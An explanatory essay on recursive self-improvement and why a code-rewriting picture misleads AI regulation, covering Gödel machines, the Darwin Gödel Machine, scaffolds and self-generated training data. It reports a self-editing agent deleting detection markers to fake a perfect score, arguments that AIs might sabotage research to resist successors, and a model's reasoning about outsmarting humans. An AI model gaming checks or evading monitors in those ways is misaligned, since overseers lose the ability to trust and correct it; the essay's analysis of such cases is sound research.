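# Why the code-rewriting picture of self-improvement misleads AI regulation

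## The picture of a program rewriting its own code, and what a modern AI model is

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which better artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up the making of still better AI. In the popular picture, a program repeatedly rewrites the weak parts of its own source code and restarts as a more capable program, without human involvement. AI systems do now help to make better AI systems, but mostly by writing the software that surrounds a model, generating data from which models learn, and carrying out research inside the companies that build models. This difference matters for regulation because laws have to be based on facts that somebody can check, and the signs of a program editing itself differ from the signs of a company using AI to build its next AI.

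### Where the picture comes from

The idea of self-improving AI began in 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". In his argument, each machine designs a new machine rather than editing its own code. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists Good's argument first among 28 publications.

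The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave self-modification its most exact form in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His hypothetical machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for mathematical proofs. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a measure of success called utility. In the standard case, utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. This is the expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T), where r is the reward at each step, t is the current step, and T is the last one.

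The proof searcher then produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate program that would rewrite the machine's software and an attempted proof about that program. It continues until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. Leaving the software as it is would allow the search to find a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that making the change now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that each change is the best available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

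He also describes the machine's limits. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The machine must therefore skip any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, including, because its time and memory are finite, those whose proofs are too long to find. A more basic obstacle for today's AI is that the method needs a complete formal description of what the program does and of what would count as doing it better. Nobody can write either for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about anything.

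The version most people know comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Cunningham's list includes his 2007 account of a "seed AI", a system built for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In 2008 he described an AI "rewriting your own source code in RAM" (the memory that holds a program while it runs). In his example, someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI happens to use that kind of algorithm in its own thinking. It can then install the new algorithm in itself and use its better memory on the next problem. Yudkowsky doubted that such a loop would produce steady progress. He thought improvement would either explode or fizzle, as it does when an optimising compiler (a program that translates source code into faster machine instructions) processes its own code and gets faster only once.

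Like Schmidhuber's machine, Yudkowsky's AI can read a description of itself and work out what a given change to that description would do.

### What a present-day model consists of

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is the product of four different things by the time it reaches users. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is a useful example because Meta published its dimensions. It has 405 billion weights, learned from more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The code sizes in the table are rough estimates that err on the high side. The code needed just to define such a network is only a few hundred lines long.

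| Part | What it is | Rough size | What an edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The human-readable program that produces the weights from data | 100,000 lines, about 4 megabytes | The next model, after a new training run |
| Data | The text and other material from which the model learns | 15 trillion tokens, about 60 terabytes | The next model, after a new training run |
| Weights | The billions of learned numbers that hold what the model can do | 405 billion numbers, about 810 gigabytes | This model, at once, in ways that are hard to foresee |
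| Scaffold | Ordinary software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts | A few hundred to many thousands of lines | The behaviour of the whole system, from its next run |

The weights take up about 200,000 times as much space as the training code. Size alone doesn't show much about where the model's abilities are, but comparing the model before and after training does. Before training, the weights are random numbers, and the model produces gibberish. After training, the same code produces fluent French and working software with the new weights. The two models differ only in their weights. The code specifies which numbers to multiply and in what order, and contains nothing about French.

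No engineer chose those numbers either. During training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training code measures the error, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. This repeats across trillions of tokens. A person who read one weight per second would need nearly 13,000 years to get through the file and would learn very little, because a single weight has no meaning that anyone could look up.

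The popular picture therefore fits only one part of a modern AI system, the scaffold. A system that improves its training code leaves itself unchanged, and somebody must still pay for the computing power to train a model with the new code. Any program can overwrite the weights in moments, but it is hard to know which of the 405 billion numbers to change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, calls the scaffold the harness and describes it as "externally inspectable and editable", including by the AI agent that runs inside it. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite this part, and there the old picture is partly right.

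A model does not know its own weights any better than outsiders do. It takes in tokens and produces tokens, and the weights process that input without being part of it, much as a person's neurons produce thoughts without appearing in them. Giving the model its own weight file does not help much. The file would be hundreds of thousands of times too long for a model that can take in a million tokens at once, and a model that used tools to load it piece by piece would be in the same position as a human researcher with the same file. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside these networks, has traced some of their internal workings but has not produced anything close to a guide for editing the weights. A model can also have a training procedure adjust its weights, but the procedure finds the new numbers without any human or machine understanding what each one does.

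### One phrase for two processes

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen objected in November 2025 that people had begun to use "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI automates AI research. He wanted to reserve the term for what Yudkowsky meant in 2008, an AI instance rewriting the algorithm it is running on. He pointed out that present systems have no special insight into their own opaque workings. An AI that does AI research would probably work as human researchers do, selecting data, tuning settings and improving the practice tasks on which models train. Lermen counted OpenAI's stated goal of full AI researchers by 2028 as this kind of automated research.

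In the discussion under the essay, a reader proposed names for the two processes, which a LessWrong forum post, *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*, describes at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) In the introspective kind, a system observes and modifies its own thinking, with access that nobody outside has. In the extrospective kind, AI systems study the literature, form hypotheses, write code, run experiments and analyse results to improve a separate system. The two kinds can also be called "narrow" and "broad" self-improvement. The narrow sense covers a system that rewrites itself from within, and the broad sense covers any loop in which AI does work that leads to better AI.

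Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates an "easy" form, in which AI researchers replace human ones, from a "hard" form, in which an AI changes itself in some way other than altering the values of its weights. An AI that found and fixed its own faulty weights would fall outside the "hard" form, even though it would be a perfect case of introspection. The newsletter Turing Post, in *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?*, does not apply the term to agents that only improve their prompts, tools and code, although they are the closest existing thing to the popular picture. Even the broad sense of the term covers a wide range. Cunningham quotes a June 2026 definition from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, under which the term means a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic added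 that nobody had achieved this yet. He also quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who distinguished that "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. A statute that used the maximalist definition would apply to nobody until a system could develop its own successor autonomously, while one that used the prosaic definition might apply to several companies as soon as it took effect.

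The narrow and broad processes would also differ in speed. Lermen considers a very fast takeoff (a rapid climb to far greater abilities) very likely for the narrow kind, because the system sees what it is changing and gets the result back at once. He expects AI-automated research to speed up development substantially too, but through slower loops. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, supports his emphasis on the length of the loop. It calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. For example, if the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations fits into a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds twelve months. If training and testing a new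 model always takes at least a month, ten years hold at most 120 generations, however capable each one is. A company that must train its next model faces a minimum like this, while a program editing itself in memory has no obvious one. Even with a minimum, AI could still advance a very long way in 120 generations, because the same study identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a definite date.

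Monitoring is easier in the broad case because separate systems pass work to each other through channels that people can record and read, such as requests from one program to another. The LessWrong post adds that established ways of checking human research, such as peer review, also apply to AI-run research, whereas no good method exists for checking a change that a system makes to its own thinking. It also expects the handover from human researchers to be gradual, and a shift to introspective improvement to be more sudden. But the broad case may be harder to regulate in one respect, according to the post's reasoning, because the findings of AI-run research can move readily between models and laboratories, while an improvement made from within might not transfer even to another copy of the same model. All of these claims are inferred from the structure of the two processes, since nobody has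 a working introspective system to test them on.

Readers of the post disputed the division itself. One argued that a model's "introspection" improves nothing permanently, because what it writes in its reasoning only feeds back into the same mechanism, which doesn't change until somebody trains the model further. Another wanted to include self-play, the method by which AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, because the loop learns from its own output and needs no outside examples. The post's author excluded self-play when the games only supply data for updating the weights. Since even people who care about the definition disagree about AlphaGo Zero, a law that used the phrase without defining it would leave the question to a judge.

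In Lermen's comparison, a system that truly understood its own workings would probably know how they encode its goals, and could carry those goals over intact into its improved self. AI systems that build successors they do not understand would face the same problem human developers face now, and each generation might drift further from what anyone intended. They might also build poor practice tasks, which the next generation might learn to cheat on. So the broad process is slower and easier to watch, but its results may be less predictable. Lermen believes that either process ends by default in loss of human control. He asserts this more than he argues for it in his short essay, but his distinction between the two processes does not depend on it.

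He thinks the narrow kind could return. Automated researchers might discover AI designs that are far easier to interpret, and a system built that way could understand its own workings. Commenters on the essay worried that, with good enough interpretability tools, an AI could adjust millions of tiny circuits in its own network one by one, repetitive work that suits it. Interpretability research, which many people pursue for the sake of safety, would then have made the narrow kind possible. Another commenter objected that progress currently comes from more computing power, human research and experiments, and that editing networks directly has achieved little for the effort. This fairly describes the past, but it is weak evidence about what better tools would allow.

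### Dismissing the loop, and looking for a machine with a will

The code-rewriting picture leads some people to conclude that there is nothing to regulate. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social impact of AI at Stanford University, argues this in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He presumes that recursive improvement means programs writing better programs to do the same job, which computers have done since the first high-level languages, such as Fortran. He sees instructing a chatbot in plain English as the end point of that development. He also argues that improvement has limits. Programmers might cut the time a web browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth, but they can't make it fetch the page before the user asks for it.

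The example is sound for browsers. Delay cannot fall below zero, and a browser with a delay of a tenth of a second is already near that limit. Nobody knows of a comparable limit just above present abilities in mathematics or chip design, and a limit far beyond human ability would leave room for all the changes that worry people. Yudkowsky himself had used the self-optimising compiler in 2008 as an example of a loop that stops. The comparison with Fortran fails for a different reason. A compiler turns a specification into instructions that carry it out, whereas training produces abilities that nobody specified and that developers discover by testing. Kaplan grants that it is "entirely feasible" for AI systems to improve themselves autonomously by increments, but adds that this would only make them more effective at pursuing the goals people set for them. That concession covers most of what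 matters to a legislator, because a company can do harm with a very effective system that follows instructions.

The opposite mistake is to wait for a single machine that decides to improve itself. Cunningham's list includes a 2007 statement by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that any rational system will want to do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib accepts the premises but draws the reverse conclusion, because if a more capable AI with different goals endangers humans, it also endangers the less capable AI that created it. He notes that words like "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

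Salib argues that the first AI could not simply give its successor the same goals, because training on the same reward can produce different ones. Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it comes to pursue bending metal, which went along with the reward. It trains a stronger successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to pursue casting. It makes more paper clips, but it competes with the first system for metal. Salib cites a real case of an AI pursuing something that went along with its reward. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. To pass on its real goals, an AI would first have to find them in its own weights, where Salib describes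 them as "spread chaotically across billions of parameters".

Salib then argues that AIs will become able to see the danger first, to improve AI second, and to guarantee the goals of the improved AI last. Most people can follow the argument about the danger, very few can do AI research, and nobody has managed to guarantee an AI's goals. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger and wait to improve AI until it could control its successor. Salib predicts a plateau at that level, "at least if AIs have their way".

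Salib's argument depends on that condition. In a footnote, he sets aside tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals and that people use to improve AI. He calls them a serious danger, but they are not self-improving in his sense. He also accepts that humans could make AI superhuman without help from a self-improving machine. If a company does the improving, the reasons for holding back no longer apply. The company expects to sell access to the new model, not to lose resources to it. It retires the old model without consulting it. Competitors press it to hurry, as Salib recognises when he discusses arms races among developers. A model can write training code or sort data for the company without having any view about whether it should have a successor. Salib does consider that capable AIs might resist by corrupting researchers' data or planting bugs. That would slow the work, but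 it would also be dangerous, and regulators can hardly rely on it.

The published research fits the picture of a company improving its models better than that of a program rewriting itself alone. Chen and colleagues sorted methods by who checks the improvement: a person who reviews each change, a person who audits the results of an automatic signal, or nobody. Nearly all the papers they surveyed belong to the middle group. Der Spiegel (2026) likewise reported that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the public knows only what the leading companies publish about their internal work, so practice there may be further along. Even so, the thing to regulate is a company, which, unlike a self-willed program, has a registered address, employees, invoices for computing power and a legal duty to keep records.

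### Four tests for a legal trigger

A legal trigger is a measurable fact that puts a legal duty or ban into effect. There is no accepted set of such facts for self-improvement, and Chen and colleagues call "governance-grade measurement of self-improvement" the most neglected area in their field. Kaplan raises the same difficulty in attacking a proposed treaty against superintelligence. He writes that no clear line divides research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not, and that a large data centre seen from a satellite may be streaming films. His objection defeats some triggers but not others. Four questions can help determine whether a proposed trigger survives it.

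1. Can an outsider observe it? A regulator, auditor or court must be able to establish the fact without simply taking the company's word. Large purchases of chips and electricity leave traces with other firms. An edit to a file on a company's own server leaves none, unless the law requires a log and lets somebody read it.
2. Does it come before the harm? A fact that emerges only after a dangerous system has acted can support a claim for damages, but it cannot hold anything back. A training run that lasts for weeks gives some notice. A program that changed itself while running might give almost none.
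3. Is it costly to evade? If a company can step round the trigger by rearranging its paperwork, the rule will catch only the careless. Evasion should cost it something it values, such as speed or the quality of the model.
4. Does it separate the dangerous from the ordinary? A trigger that fires for every software firm swamps the regulator and invites everyone to ignore it.

The popular picture suggests a rule that takes effect when an AI system alters its own code, and some bills come close to this when they refer to self-modification. Such a change happens on private machines, where outsiders can't see it. It may come before any harm, but if an AI ever does rapidly improve itself by rewriting its own code, perhaps only moments before. A company could avoid the rule with almost no loss by having an employee approve each change or by letting one model edit another's scaffold. The rule would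 apply to a hobbyist's coding assistant that updates its own settings file. But it would miss a company whose models generate the data, write the training code and run the experiments for a successor, because none of those models has changed its own code.

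## Agents that edit their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and scaffolding

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working program that rewrites its own source code and carries on as the new version. It makes a change and then tests the result on programming problems, whereas Schmidhuber's original design required a proof beforehand that the change would help.

The program is a coding agent, a language model working in a loop with tools for reading, writing and running code. Its scaffold was deliberately simple at the start, with one tool for running commands, another for viewing and overwriting files, and a short prompt. In the main experiment the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers used through Anthropic's online service. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout, and the agent rewrote only the scaffold.

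### How the loop works

The system keeps an archive of every working version of the agent. Each round starts with a random draw of a parent from this archive, with odds that favour versions that score well and have few children. If a is the share of test tasks a version solves and n is the number of its working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

A childless version that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5. After nine children, its weight drops to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless version that solves a fifth of its tasks.

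A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so keeping only improvements would have eliminated them.

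Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot uses programming exercises in six languages. OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The table also shows three controls, each with one part of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
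| Full system after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

The control in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most informative because it keeps the search but removes the recursion. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Recursion added the other 11, but the comparison is uneven because the full system cost more than twice as much to run.

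A human programmer could have suggested most of the successful edits. The first version of the agent could only overwrite a whole file, so it gave itself a way to view a few lines and replace a single passage. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best. OpenHands, a scaffold that human engineers built around the same model, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks on which the agent scored 50.0%.

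### What limits the gains

Changing the model can achieve more than rewriting the scaffold. On the full Polyglot benchmark, 80 rounds of self-editing brought o3-mini to 30.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% in the original scaffold. Moving Claude to the evolved scaffold added only 1.3 points, perhaps because the edits had made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. The SWE-bench edits transferred much better, raising the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

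Another limit is that a better version is hard to tell from a lucky one. If an agent can solve half of all tasks, its score on a random sample of 60 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 60), so a real improvement of three points is easy to miss. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods of this kind on six models, with more than ten million model calls. They concluded that progress often stalls because noisy tests fail to identify the better versions that agents have already written.

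Noise also lets bad changes through, especially when an agent reuses the same test many times. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, found that up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted were false improvements. Their method gives the agent less feedback from the test and limits the total risk of error across all decisions. It accepted no false improvements, and its final performance was close to that of the best alternatives.

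### Earlier and later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit everything that shapes its progress. Humans wrote the rules for choosing parents and the instructions that tell o1 how to look for improvements. An earlier system, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), tried to improve the improvement procedure itself. It starts with a program that asks a language model for better versions of other programs, then applies that program to its own code. A version scores well if it produces good programs. The Self-Taught Optimizer also did not change the model's weights. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, lists it as a forerunner of today's self-editing scaffolds.

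*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as the Darwin Gödel Machine, combines the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into a single program, all of which the agent can edit. This matters most outside programming, where getting better at the task does not make an agent better at editing code. In one test, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0%, a version that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, and the hyperagent scored 71%, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The hyperagent also started from 0%, but only because its first answers were in the wrong format, so part of its gain came from learning to format its answers.

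The hyperagents developed persistent memory and ways to track their own performance. These improvements also helped them produce better agents for an unrelated task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. But the models were still frozen, and humans still set the tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

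Other successors make better use of the evidence in the archive. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by how well its descendants perform. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares several attempts before it edits anything. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. A guess from that failure alone has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If the same fault caused a second failure, and the two tasks share only three parts, the chance rises to one in three. The agent can also compare its failed attempt with another version's success at the same task.

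With this method, Liu and colleagues raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model with freely downloadable weights, from 50.8% to 93.3%. That beat the public leaderboard score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which did not have the evolved scaffold. With the same scaffold, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9%.

Live-SWE-agent, which the survey also covers, comes closer to the popular picture in one respect, because it rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

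Newer evidence suggests that recursion itself may add little. *SelfSearch* (2026) repeated the control in which the starting agent makes every edit. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowered the average score by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model, compared with 11 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine. This may be because newer models already edit code well enough that a better editing scaffold makes little difference.

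### How much a scaffold adds

Scaffolds raise a model's ability in the same ways whether a human or an agent writes them. Tools let a model run a calculation or look up a fact instead of guessing. Repeated attempts help if there is a way to identify the successful ones. A model that solves a problem one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Memory lets an agent record why an attempt failed and read the note before it tries again. Several copies of a model can also split up a large task.

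The gains from these methods are limited and can require much more computing power. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of 34 ways to combine repeated attempts, revision and debate between models. The largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times the computing power. They also report that "skills", written procedures that agents can store and reuse, raised success rates by 16.2 points when humans wrote them but produced no measurable gain when models wrote them.

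Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put all such gains on one scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. A scaffold's gain is how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without it. GPT-3.5 inside an elaborate agent scaffold beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on a programming benchmark. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute, so the scaffold was worth more than a factor of ten on that benchmark. It also made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce.

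Most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a factor of five, although some involved a little extra training and so changed the weights too. They took the scores from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. The scaffold that was worth more than ten in programming was worth around 400 in question answering, an estimate they called very uncertain.

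More recent comparisons find smaller differences between scaffolds, at least for strong models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected SWE-bench scores that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for its successors Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Larger differences still appear on harder tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

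Many such comparisons rest on a single run of each combination, so luck may explain part of the difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked for this by rerunning unchanged systems. They tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds, and no scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning a single scaffold. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% whichever scaffold it used. Gaps between scaffolds were larger with some other models. OpenCode trailed its two rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of those rivals by 14 points with another model.

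Even a strong model needs a scaffold. All three scaffolds gave the model a way to run commands and see the results, and without that it could not repair software at all. The first working scaffold adds a great deal, and further refinement usually adds less. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows one case where refinement still matters. When the model could take in only about 20,000 tokens, shortening old tool results and stepping in when work stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger limit, results on the same benchmark were close with and without these changes.

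Changing the scaffold can change how many tokens a model uses even when its score hardly changes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

### Self-edited code as a legal trigger

A rule triggered by self-edited code would depend on changes that outsiders can't see, some of them on customers' machines. The rule might give some warning when a system works in rounds, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does over a two-week run. It would give almost none with Live-SWE-agent, which makes new tools and uses them within the same task.

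Developers could evade the rule by having one agent edit another, with little loss in performance. In *SelfSearch*, the score fell by less than three points when an unchanging copy of the original agent made all the edits.

The rule would also cover a lot of ordinary software. Scaffolds are easy to change, and Liu and Han note that popular ones are released more than twice a day. Many of these changes achieve little. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed 35 releases of the coding tool Qwen Code with the model held constant. Token use nearly doubled, but the tool got no better overall at solving tasks. Developers increasingly use AI to write such updates, so a coding tool that helps with its own next release could trigger the law. Meanwhile, a company could train a far stronger model without triggering it. In a benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores varied by 4.9 points across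 five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

A narrower rule might apply only when an edit raises ability by a set amount, but someone would have to measure the gain. With 445 tasks, Liu and Han had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about five points. They also had to cut off internet access, because in early trials DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. The choice of benchmark also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on which models are best, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure is very uncertain. A company that could choose its own benchmark would have a good chance of staying below the threshold.

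Regulators can still take scaffolds into account when they judge a model. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous, to leave room for what customers may add later. By their estimate, the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, whereas many people can afford to build a better scaffold for an existing model.

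The best argument for regulating self-editing agents directly is that their changes are easy to inspect. Each edit to a scaffold is text that a person can read, compare with the previous version and undo. Nobody can read a change to a model's weights in this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records which version made each change and how the result scored. This record was useful because o1's input included the hidden tests for failed tasks when it wrote its proposals. The answers could therefore have leaked into the scaffold, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

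They did find cheating in a separate experiment. Claude sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool. The researchers asked the system to stop this, and detected it with markers that the scaffold added to its log. After only two edits, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. This hid the problem from the detector without fixing it. The record of the code change clearly shows the deletion.

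The case supports inspection, but it also shows how an agent can defeat it. The agent could disable the detector because the logging code was in the scaffold it could edit, but it had no control over the archive that exposed the change. A law requiring developers and users to keep logs would therefore need to prevent the agent from editing them. Someone would also have to read the logs, which is realistic for a few large developers that a law already covers on other grounds, but much less so for everyone who runs a self-editing tool.

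## Models trained on data that models made

Rewriting a scaffold leaves the model inside it unchanged. To make the model more capable, a developer has to change its weights, usually by training it on more or better data. Models now write much of that data. The training code can stay the same from one round to the next while the data improves, so this method doesn't require a program that edits itself.

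### How a model can learn from its own answers

A model can learn from text it wrote itself when a verifier, which is a program or model, checks whether the generated answers are right. Checking an answer is often much easier than solving the problem. The basic loop has five steps.

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a verifier can check, such as programming tasks with tests.
2. The model attempts each problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
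3. The verifier checks every attempt, and the developer discards the failures.
4. The training code adjusts the weights to make the accepted answers more likely.
5. The updated model attempts the same problems again, or harder ones.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of attempts. With eight independent attempts at a problem, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.8⁸). For 1,000 such problems, the 8,000 attempts would include about 1,600 correct solutions, covering about 830 problems. Without a filter, four in five training examples would be wrong. A perfect filter keeps only the correct solutions, and by training on them the model learns to reliably solve problems it used to solve one time in five.

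The result depends on the verifier. If it accepts every correct answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, 640 mistakes get through and only 71% of the training examples are correct. The model must also succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts produce a correct answer less than 1% of the time.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, also uses the failures. One common method gives each attempt a score of (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards for all attempts at the same problem. If two of ten attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each right attempt scores +2 and each wrong one scores −0.5. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all ten succeed or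 all ten fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. As a model improves, it solves more of its problems on every attempt, so it needs harder ones to keep learning.

### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write the problems as well. Their Absolute Zero Reasoner uses one set of weights as both a proposer, which invents small Python tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. It started with a single example, a program that returns its input.

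Each task has a program, an input and the program's output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. In the last case it gets only half the pairs, so it can't pass by memorising them. Python, the verifier, runs each proposed program to get the true output, and the system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different results on two runs. Python then checks the solver's answer.

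The proposer's reward for a task is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. This pushes the proposer towards tasks that are hard but possible. Training on both roles updates the same weights.

The table shows average benchmark scores before and after this training.

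| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The models practised only on code, yet the Qwen models improved most in mathematics. The 7-billion-weight coder finished 1.8 points ahead of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. That lead is small, but the coder achieved it without any curated problems.

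"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text, and the weaker Llama model gained much less than the Qwen models. Training the proposer also made only a small difference. A 7-billion-weight model scored 45.4 overall when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, compared with 46.8 when they trained both.

The researchers also reported an "uh-oh moment", when the Llama model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single strange passage is weak evidence about a model's goals, but nobody had chosen the tasks that the model trained on. The researchers concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

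### Generated tasks and environments in 2026

Later work found that such loops tend to stall. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), they improve quickly, then become unstable after a few rounds because the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applied the idea to agents that search for information, reports little or no gain after the second round. Chen and colleagues describe a study which found that loops break down by default when they have poor control over what enters the training set, or when nothing outside the model anchors the reward.

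In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes training environments and learns to act in them. An environment is a program with a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a rule for awarding points, much like a small video game. The model also writes a hint for each environment. It then plays with and without the hint, and the difference in its average score is part of its reward for designing the environment. In one game, the hint raised the average from 0 to 1, which means the model could solve the task, but only with the hint. If the hint makes no difference, the task is either too easy or too hard even with help.

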